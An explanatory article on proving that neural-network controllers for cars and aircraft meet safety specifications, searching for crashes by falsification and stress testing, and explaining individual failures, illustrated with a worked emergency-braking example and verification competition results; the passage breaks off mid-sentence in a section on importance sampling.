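# Does a learned controller meet its specification, and why did it crash? Verifying machine-learning controllers and explaining their failures

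## Two questions about a controller: is it safe, and why did it crash?

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a physical system such as a car or an aircraft. It takes in readings like distances and speeds, and outputs commands like a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers produce the rule it follows by running a training procedure that adjusts thousands of numerical weights until the network performs well, usually in simulation. The rule is spread across those weights, so nobody can simply read it. Research groups have trained such networks to keep a safe gap behind another car, advise pilots whose aircraft are on a collision course, hold a quadrotor at a set height and dock a spacecraft.

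Anyone responsible for a learned controller faces two questions. The first, asked before it goes into service, is whether it can ever do something dangerous. Engineers call the attempt to settle this by mathematical proof *verification*. The second, asked after a crash, is what caused that particular crash. The answer is an *explanation*. Answering one question usually doesn't bring you much closer to answering the other, and a car with a one-line braking rule shows why.

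### The closed loop and the three verdicts

Control engineers call the physical system the *plant* and describe it by equations of motion. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, which collects the results of a yearly competition between verification tools, write the combination of plant and controller as

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(x, t)).

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as position and speed, u is the command that the network computes from the state, and f gives the rate at which the state changes. In the standard set-up, the network reads the state at fixed intervals, say every tenth of a second, and each command applies until the next reading. The controller and plant running together are called the *closed loop* because each command changes what the controller reads next. A *run* is one history of the loop from one starting state.

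A *specification* is a precise statement of what every permitted run must satisfy. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) points out that the specification for a network on its own usually concerns the network's outputs, while the specification for a controller concerns the states of the plant. For example, whether a command to brake is correct depends on whether the car stops in time.

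The cruise-control benchmark in the competition shows what a full specification looks like. A car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind another that moves slightly faster, and the car in front suddenly slows down. For the next five seconds, the gap must not fall below 10 m plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds, which comes to 52 m at 30 m/s. The permitted starting values make up the *initial set*. The specification doesn't cover a car that starts 60 m behind, or what happens after the five seconds.

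Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, put the general claim in symbols. Time advances in steps of length δ, and the next state is

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ,

where F is the plant's own motion, B converts commands into changes of state, and ε is a disturbance that may take any value in a stated set. To avoid danger, the loop must stay out of the unsafe states at every step up to a time limit T, from every state in the initial set and under every permitted disturbance. Their definition of a safe system also requires every run to reach a goal.

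A checking tool returns one of three verdicts. *Verified* means the tool has proved the specification for all permitted runs. *Falsified* means it has found a *counterexample*, a permitted run that breaks the specification. *Unknown* means it has done neither. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified 14 of its 23 problems in the 2026 competition, falsified 7 and left 2 unknown.

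An unknown verdict depends on the tool as much as on the controller. One of CORA's two unknown verdicts was for a double pendulum, which two other tools verified after splitting the initial set into smaller pieces. The other was for the docking spacecraft. Its simulated runs look stable, but the set of states that CORA could not rule out grew too fast for CORA to complete a proof.

### A car that brakes for a stopped obstacle

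According to the emergency-braking study in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017), whether a car can stop in time depends on its distance and speed, its dynamics, the reaction time and the road surface. The following example includes all of these factors, each in its simplest form.

A car drives at 20 m/s towards a stopped obstacle. Its controller reads the distance to the obstacle once a second. If the distance is 62 m or less, the car brakes until it stops; otherwise it holds its speed for another second. The brakes slow the car by 5 m/s every second. The specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, and the initial set contains every starting distance above 62 m.

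At 20 m/s, a car with brakes that decelerate it at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. While the reading is above 62 m, the car holds its speed and covers 20 m before the next reading, so that reading is above 42 m. The first reading that triggers the brakes is therefore between 42 and 62 m. This proves that the car always stops with at least 2 m to spare, for infinitely many starting distances, without testing any of them.

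When it rains, the brakes give only 4 m/s² on the wet road, and the car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop. The rule has not changed, so braking still begins between 42 and 62 m away, and anything under 50 m is now too close. We can compare two runs that start ten centimetres apart.

| Road | Start | Readings before braking | Braking begins | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 102.1 m | 102.1, 82.1, 62.1 | 42.1 m | stops 2.1 m short |
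| Dry | 102.0 m | 102.0, 82.0 | 62.0 m | stops 22 m short |
| Wet | 102.1 m | 102.1, 82.1, 62.1 | 42.1 m | hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s |
| Wet | 102.0 m | 102.0, 82.0 | 62.0 m | stops 12 m short |

The car in the third row measured a distance of 62.1 m and held its speed because 62.1 is more than 62. It travelled another 20 m in the next second, which left too little distance to stop. Its speed at impact is the square root of 20² − 2 × 4 × 42.1, or 7.9 m/s.

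The proof was still correct in the rain. It established that every run from the initial set is safe *if* the brakes give 5 m/s², but they no longer did.

However, the proof doesn't help us decide what to blame. Any one of four changes would have prevented the crash by itself: dry-road brakes, a threshold of 63 m in the rule, a starting point ten centimetres closer, or two readings a second. With two readings a second, the car would have started to brake at 52.1 m and stopped 2.1 m short. In the proof, all four quantities are simply numbers in a calculation.

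The interval between readings is easy to overlook because it is part of neither the brakes nor the rule. A controller that read the distance continuously would brake at exactly 62 m every time and would be safe even on the wet road. In one case from the competition, continuous reading has the opposite effect and makes the controller miss its specification. Three tools verified that the controller brings a single pendulum into a safe range of angles within half a second. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model a network that reads the state continuously, and Sasaki and colleagues report a run of that version that reaches the safe range too late. The network and the pendulum's equations were the same in both versions.

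### Four combinations of verdict and outcome

Whether a controller meets its specification or violates it, the car may or may not crash on a given day.

Two cases are unsurprising. On the dry road, the controller meets the specification and the car stops. On the wet road, from 102.1 m, it violates the specification and the car crashes.

When the car starts 102.0 m away on the wet road, the controller violates its specification, but the car still stops 12 m short of the obstacle. Such luck is common. The wet-road crashes come from starting distances between 62 and 70 m, between 82 and 90 m, between 102 and 110 m, and so on in steps of 20 m. If starting distances are spread evenly, the car stops safely in 60% of runs and hits the obstacle in the other 40%. A tester who tried 80, 100, 120 and 140 m would miss the crashes, because the car would begin braking at 60 m and stop 10 m short every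 time.

In the last combination, the controller meets its specification but the car crashes. This can happen because the proof is about a model, and the real car and road may not match it. For example, the controller was proved to meet its specification on a dry road, but the car crashed in the wet-road run from 102.1 m. If the real brakes, starting point and timing all match what the proof assumed, and the specification rules out that kind of crash, the car will not crash that way.

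In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained twelve networks to steer a small racing car round a right-angled corner in a hallway, using 21 distance readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser beams. They then used a tool called Verisig to try to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide, would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. The proof succeeded for seven of the twelve networks. Next, they ran the car in a real hallway of the same dimensions, ten times with each network.

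One of the verified controllers completed none of its ten runs without hitting a wall, and another completed two. The hallway had reflective surfaces, and when a laser beam bounced off one, the lidar reported open space where there was a wall. The proof had assumed a lidar without such faults. With most of those surfaces covered, the same two controllers were safe in nine runs out of ten.

Ten runs are a small sample, but a move from zero to nine is hard to put down to chance. The other five verified controllers managed nine safe runs out of ten even with the surfaces exposed, so the proofs were hardly worthless either. And one controller on which Verisig had run out of time was safe in all ten runs with the surfaces covered and in eight with them exposed, far better than the two that had a proof and failed. (That controller's verdict was unknown, so it may or may not violate the specification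 in the model.)

The model and the real world differ less often when someone has matched them closely. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot with a verified controller drove 500 real trials in a laboratory laid out like its simulation. It stayed safe in 99.2% of the real trials and 99.1% of the simulated ones, but completed its task less often in the laboratory (90.0%) than in simulation (98.3%). A mismatch can also arise before any hardware is involved, as it did between the proof and the highway simulator in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025).

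### Evidence about all runs and evidence about one

"The car never hits the obstacle" is a claim about every run that the assumptions allow. A single bad run refutes it, but testing can't prove it because there are always starting distances that nobody has tried. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, make the same point about falsification, the deliberate search for a violating run: if the search finds none, we can conclude nothing about safety. Proving the claim requires an argument that covers all the starting points together, like the one about readings between 42 and 62 m.

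When two tools disagree, the burden of proof therefore falls on the one that reports a violation. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organisers of a sister competition, for networks without a plant, settle such disputes. Usually nobody knows the true answer beforehand, so the organisers ask the tool reporting the violation for its counterexample and run the network on it. If the violation appears, that tool is right; if it has no valid counterexample, they count its answer as wrong. A right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero, so a tool that falsely declares a network safe does much worse than one that gives no verdict.

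"The car crashed because the road was wet" is a claim about one run. To support it, we need a record of that run: where the car started, what the controller read each second, and how much force the brakes applied. The proof contains none of this because it holds for all starting points and so cannot single out 102.1 m. We also need to compare the run with what would have happened if one thing had been different. The racing-car team made two such comparisons. Most of the crashes stopped when they covered the reflective surfaces, and similar crashes appeared in simulation when they deleted five lidar readings near the corner.

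A counterexample is a single run, produced by a verification tool, that violates the specification. According to Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, it gives only a "rudimentary understanding" of why a system behaves as it does. They distinguish knowing *that* a specification holds or fails, which model checking establishes with a justification, from understanding *why*, which requires links between causes and effects. For example, a tool that checked the braking car on the wet road might well return the run from 102.1 m. From that run alone, an engineer could not tell whether the extra ten centimetres, the second between readings or the rain mattered.

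The comparison also has to distinguish between kinds of crash. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, simulated a car with a neural controller on a track with obstacles. In one example, they removed an obstacle from a run that had ended in a collision, and the car still crashed, but in a different way. If they had recorded only "crash" or "no crash", they would have concluded that the obstacle had played no part. They therefore use a formal theory of causes for single events and ask what is enough to reproduce the same kind of crash.

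A correct explanation of one run doesn't guarantee anything about the next. Suppose the engineer studies the wet-road crash, sees that the car held its speed at 62.1 m because the threshold was 62 m, and raises the threshold to 62.1 m. The diagnosis is correct and the change fixes that run: the car that starts from 102.1 m now brakes at 62.1 m and stops with 12.1 m to spare. But a car that starts from 102.2 m reads 62.2 m two seconds later, so it holds its speed, begins to brake at 42.2 m, and hits the obstacle at about 8 m/s.

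## Writing the specification and the assumptions behind it

The specification for the braking car was short because the road was straight, the obstacle never moved and the brakes had a known strength. Real traffic is rarely that simple. Before a tool can check "do not crash", an engineer has to decide which states count as safe, where a run may start, how long it lasts, which equations describe the motion, how large the disturbances can be and what other road users may do.

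In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) made these decisions for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. The table compares their specification with that of the cruise-control benchmark from the competition Sasaki and colleagues report on.

| | Cruise control | Aircraft collision avoidance |
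|---|---|---|
| Safe states | gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 s × own speed | aircraft at least 500 ft apart |
| Initial set | gap 79 to 100 m, own speed 30 to 30.2 m/s, other car 32 to 32.2 m/s | intruder 8,000 ft away in any direction, heading inwards |
| Time limit | 5 s | 20 s |
| Motion | one lane, with air drag and a lag in the response to commands | level flight at 700 and 600 ft/s |
| Disturbances | none | none |
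| Others | the car in front gets a constant command to slow down at 2 m/s² | the intruder flies straight on |

For each car in the benchmark, the equations of motion are

ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where x is the position, v the speed, a the acceleration and c the acceleration commanded. The third equation makes the car respond gradually: after half a second, the real acceleration has closed about 63% of the difference from the command. The last term is the air drag.

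Some benchmarks do include a disturbance. In one from the same competition, a small vehicle's acceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.0001 in either direction.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

Engineers often write such requirements in *signal temporal logic*, which Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced. A formula starts from inequalities between measured quantities and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It can also contain "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each with a time window. The cruise-control rule becomes

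□[0,5] (gap − 1.4·v − 10 ≥ 0),

or "at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds, the gap is at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds' travel".

The operators can be nested. An example from Maler and Ničković requires that whenever a trigger turns on, a signal drops below 1 within 600 time units and then stays there for at least 300. The time window matters most for "eventually". Without one, "eventually" sets no limit on how long the wait may be (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

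A formula is true or false of a run, but it helps to know by how much. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, proposed grading runs with a number, now called the *robustness value*. We can compute it from the inside of the formula outwards, following the definition in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020):

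- An inequality such as x ≥ c has the value x − c.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

The run satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative. If the result is exactly zero, the run may satisfy or violate the formula.

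At 30.2 m/s, the cruise-control rule requires a gap of at least 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 m. The gap starts at 79 m, so the initial margin is 26.72 m. The robustness value of the run is the smallest margin during the five seconds.

Suppose the rear car holds 30.2 m/s while the front car, starting at 32 m/s, slows down. The gap widens slightly while the front car is still faster, then shrinks to about 67 m after five seconds. The robustness value is therefore about 15 m, so the rear car has met the specification without braking. If the run continues, the gap falls below the required distance during the seventh second, and the cars collide just after the tenth.

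A five-second proof on this benchmark would still be useful because it would rule out a network that speeds up towards the other car, but it wouldn't show that the network can brake properly.

The robustness value depends on a single worst moment, so a run that dips below the required distance once can get the same value as one that stays below it for three seconds. When "and" joins a gap in metres to a speed in metres per second, the value is the smaller of the two numbers, even though they aren't comparable. So changing the units can change the value, although not its sign.

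### Forbidding collisions or requiring a distance

The cruise-control rule is stricter than "do not collide", so a violation on this benchmark need not be a crash. For example, at 30.2 m/s, a 50 m gap between the cars violates the rule by 2.28 m.

An engineer could write "the gap stays above zero" instead, and then every violation would be a crash. But if the rule applies only up to a time limit, it would accept a run that ends with the controlled car one metre behind a stationary car and still moving at 20 m/s. A rule that requires a large enough distance would reject that run, and the distance needed depends on what the other car may do.

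### Worst-case or reasonable behaviour by others

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argues that driving would be impossible if a car had to assume the worst about other drivers. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing about neighbouring cars that swerve into it, and forbidding it to be there would amount to "staying in the parking lot". The paper instead bases its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), on the *duty of care* in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

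RSS has five rules:

- Don't hit anyone from behind.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on right of way.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule leads to a formula for the safe distance. The car in front, at speed w, brakes as hard as the model allows, at B. The rear car, at speed v, takes a time r to respond, during which it may still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The rear car's total travel minus the front car's stopping distance gives

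d = v·r + ½·a·r² + (v + a·r)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond in exactly this way, and if it stops, it must not set off again until the gap is safe. The proof that it never hits the car in front is by induction. When the gap stops being safe, the rear car has just enough room left to respond and stop, so no collision can happen before the gap is safe again or the rear car is standing still. The same argument then applies again, so the guarantee has no time limit.

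Everything depends on the numbers. Take two cars at 30 m/s, with a one-second response, no acceleration in that second, and braking of at least 5 m/s² by the rear car. The safe distance is then 120 − 450/B metres:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 30 m |
| 8 m/s² | 64 m |
| no limit | 120 m |

The last row treats every car in front as though it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because normal traffic could not flow under it. They want regulators to choose the values.

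On the same assumptions, the 52 m required by the benchmark's cruise-control rule would be enough if the car in front never braked harder than 6.6 m/s². But the rule depends only on the rear car's speed. If the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the RSS distance rises to 95 m while the cruise-control rule still requires 52 m, so a car could still be obeying the rule when it can no longer stop in time.

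*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) criticises RSS over these numbers. The car needs to know something about its own state, the car in front and the road. Conditions vary so much that it is hard to guarantee safety and still let the car drive normally. For example, if rain reduces the rear car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the 64 m distance in the table becomes 86 m.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) raises another objection, that the RSS rules are not written in a formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. It supplies a logic of obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses part of the problem differently, with a machine-checked proof that cars following the RSS rules along a lane do not collide.

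Benchmarks often assume that other vehicles behave in far fewer ways than RSS allows. The car in front gets one fixed command, and the intruder in Clavière and colleagues' study keeps its course and speed. A proof under that assumption doesn't cover an intruder that turns towards the aircraft. One compromise is to list several permitted behaviours. In the competition's other aircraft benchmark, where the controller advises a pilot to climb or descend, a pilot with no conflict to avoid may choose any of three vertical accelerations, and the proof has to hold for all three.

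### Which starts to leave out, and why to add a goal

An initial set can be too large. The braking car needs 40 m to stop on the dry road, so if it starts from 35 m, it will crash whatever its controller does. If the initial set includes that start, every controller violates the specification, and the verdict can't help us choose between them.

It takes some work to find the boundary between states from which safety is guaranteed and states from which it isn't. Manganaris and colleagues describe a calculation that finds it by working backwards from the unsafe states. It is tempting to exclude difficult starting states as well as hopeless ones. The cruise-control benchmark, for example, leaves out another car cutting in 40 m ahead, even though a good controller might well cope with it.

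Clavière and colleagues have a better reason for their choice. Their runs begin when the intruder reaches the edge of the sensors' range, which they take to be 8,000 ft. Any intruder arriving from outside must cross that circle. The specification does not cover an intruder that takes off inside the circle or one that the sensors detect late.

A different problem is that a parked car satisfies "never collide". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to its charging station. If that is all it has to do, it can stay at the station for ever. The usual remedy is to add a goal:

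□[0,T] (safe) and ◇[0,T] (at the goal).

A run can violate a combined specification without being dangerous. The small vehicle with the acceleration error must reach a target position, heading and speed within ten seconds, so arriving after eleven would count as a failure. When a tool reports a violation, an engineer has to check which half of the specification the run violated.

Rules of the form "if a pedestrian is ahead, brake" have a similar loophole, since they hold in every run without a pedestrian. A controller could pass because the initial set and the assumptions about other road users rule out any run with a pedestrian ahead.

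### Networks that read images

Aviation engineers usually break down an aircraft's requirements into requirements for each component, then check each component against its own. Clavière and colleagues explain that this rarely works for a neural network because its expected behavior is usually defined only by a set of examples, which they call a "pointwise, non-comprehensive specification".

Specifications are hardest to write for networks that take images as input. If a network's inputs are distances and speeds, an engineer can write "when the gap is below 20 m, brake". A camera image is a grid of brightness values, and nobody has a formula for which grids show a pedestrian 30 m away. The labelled training images are often the only specification of what the network should do, and they don't specify what it should do with any other image.

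Researchers can extend each example to nearby images by requiring the network to react correctly when the pixels change slightly. Alternatively, they can write the specification for the car, requiring it to keep a minimum distance from the pedestrian, and leave the network's output unspecified. They must then describe how the positions of the car and pedestrian determine the image, which is also hard.

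### Specifications from traffic law

Traffic law already defines much of what counts as correct driving, and several groups now use language models to translate it. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an earlier system, TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn German traffic rules and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic.

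*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) uses two language models to write four candidate formulas for each section of law. A program then finds sequences of events that one candidate allows and another forbids. A language model judges these sequences against the legal text, and the candidates are revised until they agree. On Virginia's driving code, whose sections average 273 words, the first candidates all had the same meaning for only 25% of sections, compared with 86.7% for a benchmark of short robot instructions.

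Nobody had correct formulas for these sections, so the team took one short sequence of events that violates each finished formula and judged whether it would also break the law. They judged that it would for 89 of 106 sections. One further formula was trivially true, so no behaviour could violate it. Other formulas lost content because the vocabulary had no terms for it. Limits in feet or miles per hour often disappeared, and a section listing several kinds of aggressive driving became "never drive aggressively".

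This test can show that a formula forbids something legal, but not that it permits something illegal. The team's own showcase formula does permit something illegal. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle as quickly as conditions permit, but the formula only requires them to do so "eventually". A driver who blocks an ambulance can still satisfy it by stopping briefly in the right-hand lane after the ambulance has gone.

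Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, derive plain-language requirements from Chinese law. They sorted 310 provisions by the road conditions in which each applies, so that a language model receives only those relevant to a scene and extracts what the car must and must not do. They tested the method on 5,897 recorded scenarios, which reduce to 896 distinct combinations of conditions, and compared the results with handwritten requirements. On a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, the method reached 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions, about twice the best alternative. However, word overlap is weak evidence that two requirements mean the same thing.

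Their field test is more convincing. They installed the system as a monitor in 20 automated vehicles at a national competition, on real roads with simulated traffic, and experts confirmed the violations it reported. More than half failed to give way properly to others with priority, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally.

Most of those crossings may have been safe, and some crossings prevent crashes. Jian and colleagues accept that a car may sometimes have to break a rule in an emergency. If a specification requires a car both to never cross a solid line and to never collide, no controller can satisfy it when crossing the line is the only way to avoid a crash.

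## Searching for a crash before attempting a proof

Once the specification is written, an engineer can simulate the controller and look for violations before attempting a proof, since simulations usually take less computation than proofs. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the proof tool CORA first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the specification, CORA recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds, because an ordinary simulation is approximate and could show a violation that isn't real. If no run violates the specification, CORA attempts a proof.

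Falsification tools search in a more directed way. Most of them repeat four steps:

1. Choose a scene, meaning a starting state and anything else that may vary, such as obstacles or sensor noise.
2. Simulate the closed loop in that scene.
3. Compute the robustness value of the run.
4. If the value is negative, stop and return the run. If not, change the scene in a way that should lower the value, and go back to step 2.

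The braking car on the wet road makes a small example, since only its starting distance varies. The specification is that the gap to the obstacle stays above zero. If the simulator lets the car roll on through the obstacle, the robustness value is the distance at which braking begins minus the 50 m that the car needs to stop. A search that starts at 80 m and moves 4 m at a time goes like this:

| Start | Braking begins | Robustness value |
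|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 60 m | +10 m |
| 76 m | 56 m | +6 m |
| 72 m | 52 m | +2 m |
| 68 m | 48 m | −2 m |

The fourth run is a counterexample, in which the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s. A closer counterexample starts from 82.1 m. The car begins to brake at 42.1 m, which gives a value of −7.9 m. The search moved away from it because the value rises from +10 to +12 m between 80 and 82 m, then drops suddenly. If the only dangerous starts had been just beyond 82 m, a search that always moved towards lower values would have missed them. Practical tools therefore spend some of their runs exploring elsewhere.

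Most searches vary more than one number. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. Ten numbers describe the driver's pedal movements: seven throttle positions and three brake positions, spread evenly over 50 seconds and joined by smooth curves. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness value is about +0.4. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the value is −0.2.

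### Choosing the next run

Random sampling needs only a simulator and a way to draw scenes. It works well when crashes are common. Because its runs are independent, they also give an estimate of the crash rate.

Optimisation methods use earlier robustness values to choose the next scene. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the robustness value of untried scenes, then simulates a promising one. A genetic algorithm keeps a small population of scenes and repeatedly combines and alters the best of them. These methods work well when a fixed list of numbers describes the scene and the robustness value changes fairly smoothly with those numbers.

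Planning-based search borrows algorithms that robots use to find a path through a cluttered space. Most versions grow a tree of partial runs by simulating short stretches under different disturbances and extending some of the branches. This works for "never collide", which a partial run can violate, but not for "reach the goal", because a partial run may not have got there yet.

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, built a tree of complete runs instead. They tested a car steered along a winding track by a neural network that uses lidar, and searched for positions of three round obstacles that would make it crash. Each node in the tree is a layout of obstacles and the car's whole run through it. The search picks a node, moves some obstacles and simulates again from the moment the car's lidar would first have detected the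 change, since the run before then stays the same.

They ran each method 20 times and counted its calls to the neural network before it found a crash. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Layouts tried | Network calls |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree search, unguided | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree search, expanding the nearest misses | 116 | 5,503 |
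| Tree search, nearest misses plus exploration | 89 | 4,524 |

The unguided tree tried more layouts than Bayesian optimisation but called the network less often, because it reused the early part of each run. Guidance cut the calls by about another third. The comparison used one car on one track and ran Bayesian optimisation with its default settings, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Planning is most useful when simulation takes a lot of compute and a small change to the scene leaves much of the run unchanged. Elimelech and colleagues later explained the same car's crashes.

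### Adaptive stress testing: looking for likely failures

The methods so far accept any crash, however unlikely. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into our lane at the last moment, so some failure can often be found. They look for the *most likely* failure instead. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The program controls the surroundings of the system under test and is rewarded for causing a failure through plausible events.

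Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. The program chose the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of them. If a run ended without a collision, the program lost 10,000 points plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. Each time step before a collision also cost it

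log(1 + M),

where M measures how far the chosen accelerations and errors were from their expected values. The highest score therefore goes to a collision that needs little unusual behaviour.

The program found collisions by exploiting a flaw in the car's driving rule, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. Koren and colleagues knew the rule was unsafe, so the experiment shows that the method can exploit a known weakness. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose the disturbances, found collisions that were more likely to occur than those found by a tree-search method, and it needed fewer simulation steps.

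Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision (within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically) in 18. The search steered the simulated pilots towards near-collisions, so 18% is not an estimate of how often encounters are dangerous. When another team simulated nearly six million encounters without steering them, a version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000.

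Adaptive stress testing is useful when an engineer has a believable model of how likely each disturbance is and wants to know which failures to fix first. It can also compare two versions of a system by searching for failures that only the new one has. However, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that the method tends to return crashes that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same kinds repeatedly. They got more varied failures by building knowledge of driving into the search.

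### The 2026 falsification competition

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per attempt. The organisers re-ran many of the reported counterexamples to check them. The table shows four requirements for the car with the automatic gearbox. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts and the average number of simulations those attempts took.

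| Requirement | Random sampling | Bayesian optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (14) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, stay there for 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (37) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed below 50 for the first 8 s | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |

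The Bayesian tool was at a disadvantage because it had to split its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements. The reinforcement-learning tool, CRLFal, gets feedback at each step about what is pushing the run towards a violation, whereas most tools get one number at the end.

The language model, GPT-5, found a way to break the speed limit on its first simulation every time. Its prompt includes the requirement and the names of the inputs, and full throttle is an obvious way to make a car go fast. On the fourth-gear requirement, where common sense helps less, it needed over three times as many simulations as random sampling.

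Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues saw the same pattern with a smaller model. Their tool ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements when they compared it with the 2025 competition results. But on a neural network that positions a levitating magnet, it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while random sampling succeeded in all ten. (They allowed their tool only 100 simulations per attempt, but random sampling needed just 39 on average.)

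Khandait and colleagues do not name a best method. An engineer can reasonably begin with random sampling, then ask a language model for obvious bad cases, and use the slower methods if neither finds a crash.

### What a clean search shows

If each random run independently crashes with probability p, the chance that n runs produce no crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n runs without a crash give 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 such runs, the crash rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

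Small test sets can easily miss rare crashes. In the obstacle-track experiment, random sampling needed 182 layouts on average to find a crash, so roughly one layout in 182 makes the car crash. A tester who tried 100 random layouts would have had a 58% chance of seeing no crash.

The bound also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. On the wet road, 40% of evenly spread starting distances lead to a crash, so six random starts would include at least one crash with 95% probability. But a tester who took 1,000 starts between 71 and 82 m would see no crashes. The 0.3% bound would be correct for those starts but far too low for the full range.

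This happened in the competition, where random sampling made ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each to break the 120 speed limit and never did. Those 15,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.02% on the probability of breaking the limit, but the bound applies only to random pedal movements, and a driver who floors the accelerator breaks the limit every time.

For a guided search, the 3/n bound doesn't hold, because each run depends on the ones before it. We also can't conclude much when several good tools find no violation. One competition benchmark is a steam condenser with a neural controller, which must keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from the 30th to the 35th second. None of the tools that tried it in the 2026 competition found a violation. One of them, Part-X, also estimates the share of violating inputs, and its 95% upper bound was zero. But in 2025, FReaK, which didn't enter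 in 2026, found a violation in all ten of its attempts, after 45 simulations on average. Part-X's bound relies on a statistical model of how the robustness value varies between the tested points, and that model can be wrong.

Proof tools can find what sampling misses: one highway-driving network had 1,000 clean simulated runs and then failed verification.

### Estimating the rate of rare crashes

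An introduction to safety testing from the Stanford AI Lab separates three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The simplest way to estimate that probability is to draw n runs from the distribution expected in service and divide the number of crashes by n. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, note that this method is inefficient and inaccurate when failures are rare.

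*Importance sampling* makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then corrects for having done so. Each crash counts with the weight

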